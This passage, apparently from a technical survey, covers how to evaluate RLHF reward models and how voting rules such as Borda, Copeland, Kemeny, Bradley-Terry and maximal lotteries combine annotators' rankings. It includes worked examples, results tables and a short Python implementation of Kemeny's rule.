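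With a gold reward model, the simplest solution is to add noise only to the training labels. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does this with small networks and artificial reward functions. Noisier training comparisons led to higher and more variable regret on clean test data. If an experiment needs noisy test labels, the researcher can still calculate the accuracy ceiling. For Bradley-Terry noise like that used by Sun and colleagues, the ceiling is the average probability that a test pair is labeled correctly.

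Nobody knows the highest accuracy a reward model could reach on human labels. The agreement rates in the Aya project, discussed earlier, imply that a perfect model would match one person's choices between 67% and 80% of the time, depending on how the disagreements are spread over pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the best one matched 66.6% of the votes that weren't ties. If Arena voters are about as consistent as Aya's annotators, that model's accuracy could be close to the maximum or well below it.

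### Ten reward models, each in turn the truth

Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, each with a different share of the labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured accuracy on the response pairs in RewardBench, a widely used test set, and optimised a language model on RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts.

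Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the share of the gain kept under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy often kept quite different shares. The 90 combinations are far from independent, since each reward model appears in 18 of them, so these correlations are less certain than the sample size suggests. In a later comparison of KL penalties, the correlation for PPO was 0.48 without a penalty and 0.67 with a moderate one, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment.

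The most informative test pairs depended on the optimisation method. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted regret best when the preferred response came from the middle of the gold ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, pairs that compared top responses with middling ones worked better. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the language model further towards high-reward responses, so mistakes near the top matter more.

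The choice of test prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while accuracy on ordinary chat had a correlation of only 0.29. Matching the categories didn't reliably improve predictions of PPO results.

Flipping labels produces reward models with much the same flaws to different degrees, which probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. When Wen and colleagues instead trained reward models on different portions of the data, accuracy predicted best-of-n regret less well than it did for models of different sizes trained on the same data. They suggest that the reward models were too similar in accuracy to be told apart by it. Developers choosing between good reward models often face the same problem.

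### More responses per prompt

Wen and colleagues had five responses to each prompt instead of two, so they could test reward models on a whole list. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each of several test measures and the share of the gain kept.

| Test measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.66 | 0.67 |
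| Spearman correlation over the list | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Share of the gain kept in best-of-five | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Calibration error, the gap between the win probabilities implied by score differences and the observed win rates, was nearly useless here. The other list measures were slightly better than one pair per prompt and hard to tell apart from each other. They improved stability more clearly, as the correlation varied between resampled test sets by about 0.04 for single pairs but by less than 0.02 for all ten pairs. None of the list measures matched the correlation of 0.75 that RewardBench's original pairs achieved for best-of-n, so the choice of responses can matter more than their number.

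For a fixed total number of responses, longer lists yield more pairs to compare. Ten responses form five pairs when split into lists of two, but 20 pairs when split into two lists of five. In the experiments, adding responses per prompt generally improved the correlation more than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

To account for annotation effort, Wen and colleagues gave every design the same number of pairwise comparisons, which a simulated annotator with Bradley-Terry noise used to sort each list. Longer lists still helped for best-of-n, but when few comparisons were allowed, the benefit faded quickly as lists grew. Longer lists gave no significant advantage for PPO. Sorting five responses takes about seven comparisons and orders ten pairs, so it saves only a few comparisons, and one wrong answer can misorder several pairs.

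Later work supports using several responses if they are varied. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used 14 public reward models to compare how well 16 test designs predicted overoptimisation on mathematics problems. It measured overoptimisation as the area between the proxy's reward curve and the true one. A design that paired one correct answer per problem with one incorrect answer from a randomly chosen model explained 82% of the variation in overoptimisation between reward models. Using nine incorrect answers from different models raised this to 94%. A design with three restyled versions of one incorrect answer explained only 21%.

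Malik and colleagues found an even stronger link for best-of-n than Wen and colleagues did. Across 113 reward models, the average score on their benchmark had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven other benchmarks, which tested skills including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

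Benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less accurately. In runs with 17 reward models, the lowest-scoring models produced the worst results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 all led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

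Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as on their order. At each step, the algorithm makes responses with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response that the language model is likely to write, training barely changes the language model, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

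Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the language model's own responses to a prompt. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the other conditions held fixed. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, but it wouldn't help a reward model whose large gaps are all between responses that the language model almost never writes.

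To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several rewards adjusted to a common scale. They treated a gold reward model's scores as the true reward. One proxy ranked responses exactly as the gold model did but with smaller gaps between scores. They trained five other proxies on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The table shows four of the rewards.

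| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy trained on the language model's responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Proxy trained on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.31 | 59% |
| True order with compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate proxy with compressed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one imperfect proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. The share of the true-reward gain that a proxy keeps can therefore exceed 100% in a short training run, which would make regret negative. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

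After one pass, the increase in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from six proxies, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow, so they show that accuracy can fail to predict the increase, but not how often it does. In a separate test with public reward models, the reward model with the highest variance was too inaccurate to give the best results, and the best reward model differed between language models.

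None of this affects best-of-n, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, found that some reward errors can help training. The simulation had one excellent response worth 1, one mediocre response worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, training first moved towards it and stalled. Wrongly giving the mediocre response a reward of −1 let training move straight to the excellent one.

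They used this idea to adjust accuracy so that it ignores a mistake if all the rejected responses score below the average for the language model's own responses, because training wouldn't normally make those rejected responses more likely. With 13 public reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These correlations are lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for accuracy, probably in part because public reward models differ in many more ways than their share of flipped labels.

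### Do the conclusions carry over to people?

Frick and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of these experiments with human judges. They used nine public reward models to label responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained a separate copy of the language model on each set of labels with DPO, and put all nine copies on Chatbot Arena. Users cast 12,190 votes comparing these models and three unmodified ones. The best copy would be expected to beat the original about 55% of the time, while four of the nine scored slightly below the original.

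Pairwise accuracy on earlier human votes was the best predictor of the final scores. Its correlation with them was 0.77, although with only nine reward models the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Scoring each reward model mainly on its weaker categories raised the correlation to 0.80. Rank correlation barely predicted the final scores, but Frick and colleagues used it to compare rankings of 20 language models rather than rankings of several responses to one prompt, so their result doesn't contradict what Wen and colleagues found with list measures.

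Best-of-n measures also predicted the human results less well than pairwise accuracy on human votes did. Frick and colleagues offer two explanations. Their best-of-n tests rewarded correct answers, which people don't always prefer, and DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so it has less opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes. A different measure might therefore work best for a developer using reinforcement learning.

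Kim and colleagues checked a gold reward model against the correctness of mathematical answers, which doesn't come from a reward model. They calculated how well each of their 16 test designs predicted overoptimisation, first using the gold scores as the truth and then using correctness. In the published figures for one of their two language models, 118 of the 120 pairs of designs are in the same order under both. This is good evidence that a gold reward model can identify better test designs, at least in mathematics. However, the researchers chose their gold model because it was the best of the 14 at selecting correct answers, and correctness is much easier to define than human preference.

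The evidence for reward variance is less direct because neither Razin and colleagues nor Shang and colleagues used human judges. Shang and colleagues did get similar results with a second gold reward model and with a GPT model as judge. The argument that small gaps slow training doesn't depend on where the true reward comes from, so it should also hold for human preferences. The size of the effect could differ, as the best KL penalty did in AlpacaFarm.

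A single true reward also leaves out disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models predicted similar score gaps whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair, even after training on every annotator's label separately. Pairwise accuracy can't detect this fault because it measures only whether the order is right, not the size of the gap. To test for it, a researcher has to simulate annotators with different tastes and compare the reward model's predicted probability that a response wins its pair with the share of annotators who prefer that response.

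## Testing methods that combine many annotators' rankings

A reward model gives each response one score, even if the annotators have different preferences. Training it therefore combines their preferences, much as an election does. Voting researchers have studied many explicit rules for combining rankings, and they often compare these rules using synthetic rankings.

### Five rules that disagree about one profile

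An earlier example, in which a Bradley-Terry fit misses the Condorcet winner, also distinguishes between the other rules. With the responses relabeled, three annotators rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. All five annotators prefer B to C.

| Rule | Procedure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda | Give a response one point each time an annotator ranks it above another | B 7, A 6, C 2 |
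| Copeland | Count how many other responses each response beats by majority | A 2, B 1, C 0 |
| Kemeny | Find the order with the smallest total swap distance to the rankings | A, B, C |
| Bradley-Terry fit | Split the rankings into pairs and find the rewards that make them most likely | B 1.55, A 1.24, C 0 |
| Maximal lotteries | Find a random mix of responses that no response beats more than half the time | A every time |

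Under the Kemeny rule, the order A, B, C matches three annotators exactly and is two swaps from each of the other two, for a total of 4 swaps. The order B, A, C is one swap from each of the five, for a total of 5. Maximal lotteries solves the same game as Nash learning, but over a fixed list of responses and without a penalty for moving away from an original model. It needs to randomise only when no response beats or ties all the others.

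Three of the five annotators rank A first, and the other two rank it last. All five rank B first or second. Borda and a Plackett-Luce fit to the whole rankings both put B first. Copeland puts A first because it counts B's 5–0 win over C the same as each of A's 3–2 wins.

### Why a Bradley-Terry fit follows Borda

Bradley-Terry rewards follow total wins because, at the best fit, the model's expected number of wins for each response equals its actual number. If the two differed, changing that response's reward would improve the fit. In the example, the fitted rewards give B a 57.6% chance of beating A and an 82.4% chance of beating C. Over five comparisons with each, B's expected total is 7 wins, which is its Borda score.

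Of any two responses, the one with the higher reward is more likely to beat any third response, and more likely than not to beat the other. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, its expected number of wins is higher, and so is its actual number, so ranking the responses by reward gives the Borda order. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves this result, credits it to Siththaranjan and colleagues, and warns that it may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others.

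The argument also requires the win chance to rise with every increase in the reward gap. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) allows the win chance to stay constant over some ranges of the gap, so responses with different rewards can have the same expected total. It recommends ranking by the sum of each response's win probabilities instead of by reward.

As with cycles, the choice of which pairs annotators compare can change the winner. If nobody compares B with C in the example, the fit scores A 0.41 above both B and C, and A wins even though the comparisons involving A haven't changed.

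Developers can also make the fit match Copeland's ranking by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. A response's total wins are then the number of majorities it won, which is its Copeland score. This explains why, in the result by Xiao and colleagues mentioned earlier, a reward model trained on majority choices ranks a Condorcet winner first.

### The standard test

To compare rules on synthetic data, researchers usually follow these steps:

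1. Draw a true order, or true rewards that imply one.
2. Sample a ranking from each of m annotators.
3. Apply every rule to the same profile, breaking ties at random.
4. Measure the swap distance between each result and the true order, and the true reward lost by choosing the rule's top response.
5. Repeat with new profiles, several values of m and several noise levels.

The test needs small groups of annotators or a lot of noise to separate the rules, because under Mallows or Plackett-Luce all five find the best response once there are enough annotators. Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries also choose the same winner whenever a Condorcet winner exists. Short lists usually have one, so only the few remaining profiles can separate these three rules by their winners. If n changes, the noise must be set with the care described earlier.

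### Each model favours its own rule

The main risk is that the choice of model for generating the rankings can determine which rule performs best. Under Mallows noise, the order most likely to be true is the one with the smallest total swap distance to the annotators' rankings, which is the order Kemeny's rule picks. The Plackett-Luce fit has the same advantage on Plackett-Luce data, so each method tends to do well on data from its own model.

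The true order that best fits the five annotators' rankings above depends on the model assumed. Under a Mallows model with φ = 0.5, their rankings are twice as likely if the truth is A, B, C as if it is B, A, C, because the total distance is one swap smaller. Under a Plackett-Luce model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the best, middle and worst responses, they are about 3.3 times as likely if the truth is B, A, C as if it is A, B, C. The difference comes mainly from the two annotators who ranked A last. If the truth were A, B, C, an annotator would report B, C, A with probability 0.095 under Mallows but only 0.029 under Plackett-Luce.

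Kemeny's rule is the maximum likelihood estimator of the true ranking under the Mallows model, so a study that generates only Mallows rankings and concludes that Kemeny is the most accurate rule has mostly confirmed a known result. It's better to test every rule on data from every generator, including some generators that favour none of the rules and some that assume no true ranking shared by the annotators.

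| Generator | What to measure | Rule with an advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mallows | Distance to the central order | Kemeny |
| Plackett-Luce | Distance to the order of the rewards | Plackett-Luce fit |
| Mallows with a different φ for each annotator | Distance to the central order | None of the five, since the best rule gives careful annotators more weight |
| Rewards plus normally distributed noise | Distance to the order of the rewards | None exactly |
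| Groups with different rewards | Average reward, and reward of the worst-off group | Depends on the measure |
| Annotators and responses as points | Average distance from annotators to the chosen response | Depends on the measure |

The last two generators have no true order to recover, but the researcher still knows how much each simulated annotator values each response, so the test can measure how well a rule serves the annotators. To do this, the researcher must decide whose satisfaction counts and how to add it up.

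### Ranking agents from noisy scores

The January 2026 study of active evaluation by Lanctot and colleagues shows that a rule's advantage can disappear when it isn't given complete rankings. The Mallows simulations described earlier had eight agents and 50 tasks. The program converted each task's ranking into an average score between 0 and 100 for each agent. In each of 10,000 rounds, a method received noisy scores for two agents on one task and updated its overall ranking.

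The researchers repeated the test with real results from eight agents on 57 Atari games. The table gives the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order, averaged over all rounds. Elo, the rating system from chess, is a Bradley-Terry model on a different scale.

| Method | Mallows, φ = 0.3 | Atari |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of raw scores | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Elo | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7% | 0.8% |
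| Kemeny-based method | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Copeland | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3% | 2.2% |

The Kemeny-based method did not perform best on Mallows data, probably because it used one noisy comparison at a time instead of the rankings. With complete rankings from all 50 tasks, Kemeny recovered the true order in all 1,000 simulations at φ = 0.3. At φ = 0.6, it put only about 0.5% of pairs in the wrong order on average.

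Averaging raw scores did best on the synthetic data and worst on Atari. The synthetic scores were evenly spaced over the same range in every task, with the same amount of noise, which suits averaging. The researchers also rescaled the Atari scores to a common range, but the gaps between agents and the amount of noise still differed from game to game. Repeating the test with Plackett-Luce wouldn't reveal this problem, because the repeat generated scores in the same way. Tests that pair every rule with every generator should therefore vary how rankings are turned into data, as well as the rankings themselves.

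The Atari test has a similar problem. Nobody knows the true order of the agents, so the researchers used the Kemeny order, which has the smallest total swap distance to the 57 game rankings. This choice favours methods that minimise swap distance, including Soft Condorcet Optimization, which came first. Elo's results are more impressive because it came close to the best method without minimising swap distance.

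Another test added eight near-copies of agents and scored only the order of the original eight. When votes are complete, adding copies can't change the winner under Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that builds an order from the largest majorities down. In this test, however, Ranked Pairs' error roughly doubled, while Elo's rose by about half. With 16 agents there are 120 pairs to compare instead of 28, so each pair gets less data. The guarantee for complete votes doesn't ensure that the rule is accurate when comparisons are scarce.

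### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Kemeny's rule is slow for long lists because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) replaces the search with ratings that a program can adjust gradually. Whenever an annotator ranks response a above response b, the loss increases by

1 / (1 + exp((r(a) − r(b))/τ))

where r is the rating and τ is a temperature. The term is near 0 if the ratings clearly agree with the annotator and near 1 if they clearly disagree, so the total is a smooth version of Kemeny's count of disagreements. This is the same shape as the Mallows-type loss that Tang and Feng used to train language models. The Bradley-Terry loss has no upper limit, which gives the two annotators who put A last more influence over the result.

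With complete rankings, no other response can be rated higher than a Condorcet winner. In each pair that includes the winner, more annotators prefer it than prefer the other response, so raising its rating always lowers the loss, and the loss is lowest when the winner has the highest rating the program allows. In the profile of five annotators, this puts A first, whereas Elo would put B first.

Across 865 real profiles from PrefLib, the method's rankings differed from the Kemeny order, the one with the fewest disagreements, on between 0% and 4.3% of pairs on average. In simulated tournaments with a known true order, it was the most accurate of the methods tested when at least 59% of the data were missing. It also came closest to the best order for held-out games in a collection of 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. The PrefLib and Diplomacy results measure closeness to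 the Kemeny order, so they show that the approximation works but don't test whether that order is the right goal.

For short lists, an approximation is unnecessary. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used the method to combine rankings of 16 candidates across games, because an exact search would cover about 21 trillion orders. But the best way to order the last few candidates doesn't depend on the order of those above them. A program can therefore solve the problem once for each subset, and 16 candidates have only 65,536 subsets:

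```python
from functools import lru_cache

def kemeny(rankings):
    n = len(rankings[0])
    place = [{x: i for i, x in enumerate(r)} for r in rankings]
    against = [[sum(p[b] < p[a] for p in place) for b in range(n)]
               for a in range(n)]

    @lru_cache(None)
    def best(rest):
        if not rest:
            return 0, ()
        options = []
        for a in rest:
            cost, order = best(rest - {a})
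            cost += sum(against[a][b] for b in rest)
            options.append((cost, (a,) + order))
        return min(options)

    return best(frozenset(range(n)))
```

For the five annotators, with A, B and C numbered 0, 1 and 2, the function returns a distance of 4 and the order 0, 1, 2.

### Six methods and 15,000 rankings

Researchers often apply several rules to real data and treat agreement between them as a sign that the result is robust. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* did this with five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the original and four trained on judgments from different selections of human raters. One selection was a panel of 145 people, drawn by a lottery designed to match the US population. For each of 3,000 questions, GPT-5.2 ranked the five models' answers five times, producing the 15,000 rankings mentioned earlier.

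Borda, Copeland, Kemeny, Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and Mallows all produced the same order, with the panel-trained model first and the original model last. However, the six methods are not six independent checks:

- The study's "Copeland" score is a model's wins minus its losses over all individual judgements, which is Borda on another scale. The panel-trained model has an average Borda score of 2.459 out of 4, and its win rate is the same number divided by 4, or 61.5%.
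- The central order of a fitted Mallows model is the Kemeny order by definition.
- Bradley-Terry follows total wins when every pair appears equally often, as it does here.

That leaves roughly three different methods: Borda, Kemeny and Plackett-Luce. All three also use the same judge, GPT-5.2, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias in its choices.

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce scores differ more than the orders do. The original model scores −0.43 in one fit and −0.58 in the other, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. By the test described in the previous sections, this mismatch suggests that Plackett-Luce doesn't describe the rankings. However, the Bradley-Terry fit had less data because it used only one comparison per pair for each question.

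The fitted Mallows φ of 0.219 needs converting before anyone uses it in a simulation. The value makes sense if the study used the exp(−φd) form of the model, in which case it corresponds to φ = 0.80 in the notation used here and the judge reversed 41% of pairs. Without the conversion, 0.219 would mean that the judge reversed only about 10% of pairs. That doesn't fit the close results, since the panel-trained model beat the one trained on all raters only 61.8% of the time, and another pair was closer, at 52.0%.

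### Tests against basic principles

A simulation can show which rule recovers a true order most accurately, but annotators with different values may have no true order to recover. Voting theory instead checks rules against principles called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every annotator prefers one response to another, the result must rank it higher.
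- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the model can produce an order that agrees with the majority on every pair, the result must be that order.

Borda satisfies the first but not the second, as the profile of five annotators shows. The same is true of a Bradley-Terry fit if it can give each response any reward and annotators compare all pairs equally often. But a reward model has to compute rewards from features of the text. Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a Bradley-Terry fit can fail both.

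An example adapted from their proof has six responses, each described by two features. The responses A′, B′ and C′ are almost identical to A, B and C, respectively.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, and 40% rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. The two groups agree only that C′ is better than C. With fitted weights of about 0.22 for the first feature and 0.09 for the second, C′ loses 0.022 on the first feature and gains less than 0.005 on the second, so it scores below C. Weights of 1 and 3 would have matched the majority on every pair. Fitting doesn't find these weights because the loss depends mostly on the large differences between A, B and C, while C and C′ score almost the same under any reasonable weights.

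Training on majority choices fixes the second failure but not the first. With fixed features, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can always respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a modified Copeland rule. Among the responses that some set of weights could put first, it chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills the next places in the same way, rejecting any order that contradicts a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms and runs in a reasonable time.

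The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real reward models break these principles. Developers usually train the whole network, which can learn new features to separate C from C′. The result is most relevant to small proxies trained on stored representations, such as those in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

Another approach measures how satisfied people are on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate a rule's distortion. This is the highest average value any choice could give people, divided by the average value of the rule's choice. A distortion of 2 means people get half the average value that was possible. Each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by β. A larger β makes choices more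 consistent.

Some loss is unavoidable. In an example with β = 5, 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A wins about half of its comparisons with any other response, because the minority almost always chooses it and the majority rejects it only 62% of the time. Every other pair is also split evenly. No rule can therefore distinguish A from the rest using one comparison per person, even though A's average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

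In the worst case, with one comparison per person, the distortion of any rule is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

if the list is long enough. Maximal lotteries achieves exactly this limit when comparisons are plentiful. Borda's distortion is at most the square of the limit, and for large β its worst case is at least about β, twice that of maximal lotteries.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Worst case for maximal lotteries | Upper limit for Borda |
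| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as annotators become more consistent because consistent choices, like the noiseless labels described earlier, don't show how strong a preference is. Inconsistent choices provide some of that information, since people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak.

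Asking each person several questions could in principle help, because a rule could then use the relationships between one person's answers. But the same lower limit applies to any rule, including Borda and maximal lotteries, that rarely picks a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. In the example, if the minority were slightly smaller, A would lose every majority vote but still have the highest average value.

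RLHF does worse when a penalty keeps the language model close to its original responses. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response C, so the fitted rewards mainly reflect how A and B do against C. The rewards can then rank A and B in the wrong order. If the penalty prevents the model from giving C often, the model has to choose between A and B, and it chooses the worse one. Gölz and colleagues show that this loss can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee as maximal lotteries, whatever the penalty and however the developer samples the pairs. These results cover the worst case over all possible populations, so they don't show how much RLHF loses with ordinary annotators.

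### The case for scores

Despite these results, there is a good case for score-based rules such as Borda and Bradley-Terry, because a fitted reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen, which training a language model requires. Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries only rank or choose among the responses in the profile, so a developer needs another model to extend their results to new text. Nash learning does this with a preference model, but its training problem is harder.

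Borda also looks much better with noisy choices than in older theory. If people always choose their preferred response, its distortion has no upper limit. With Bradley-Terry choices and comparison pairs drawn independently, Gölz and colleagues give it a finite limit that doesn't depend on the number of responses. Borda counts wins, which uses the information about preference strength in noisy choices, while Copeland discards that information by reducing each pair to a majority. In the profile of five annotators, B would also have the higher average value if each annotator valued first, second and third place at 2, 1 and 0. However, the response most annotators ranked first would lose.

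The average may be the wrong goal. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one choice per person. It then used the ratings to measure how well different methods served six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age and coffee expertise. The benchmark for each group was the best fixed mix of coffees for that group. Every mix had to stay fairly close to giving each coffee an equal chance.

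Nash learning produced higher average satisfaction than the equal mix, but lower satisfaction for several groups. Its distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28, compared with 1.12 for picking a coffee at random. A method that could offer different mixes to different groups reached 1.08. A second test used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by a language model playing different people. The figures were 1.36 for Nash learning, 1.74 for random choice and 1.07 for the group-based method. Random choice did badly in this test partly because two of the answers were wrong.

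The researchers chose some groups because their tastes differed from the average, so the measured benefit is probably larger than it would be for typical groups. The developer must also know each user's groups in advance. That may be realistic for a chatbot with user accounts, and the developer then has less need for a single rule that settles every disagreement.
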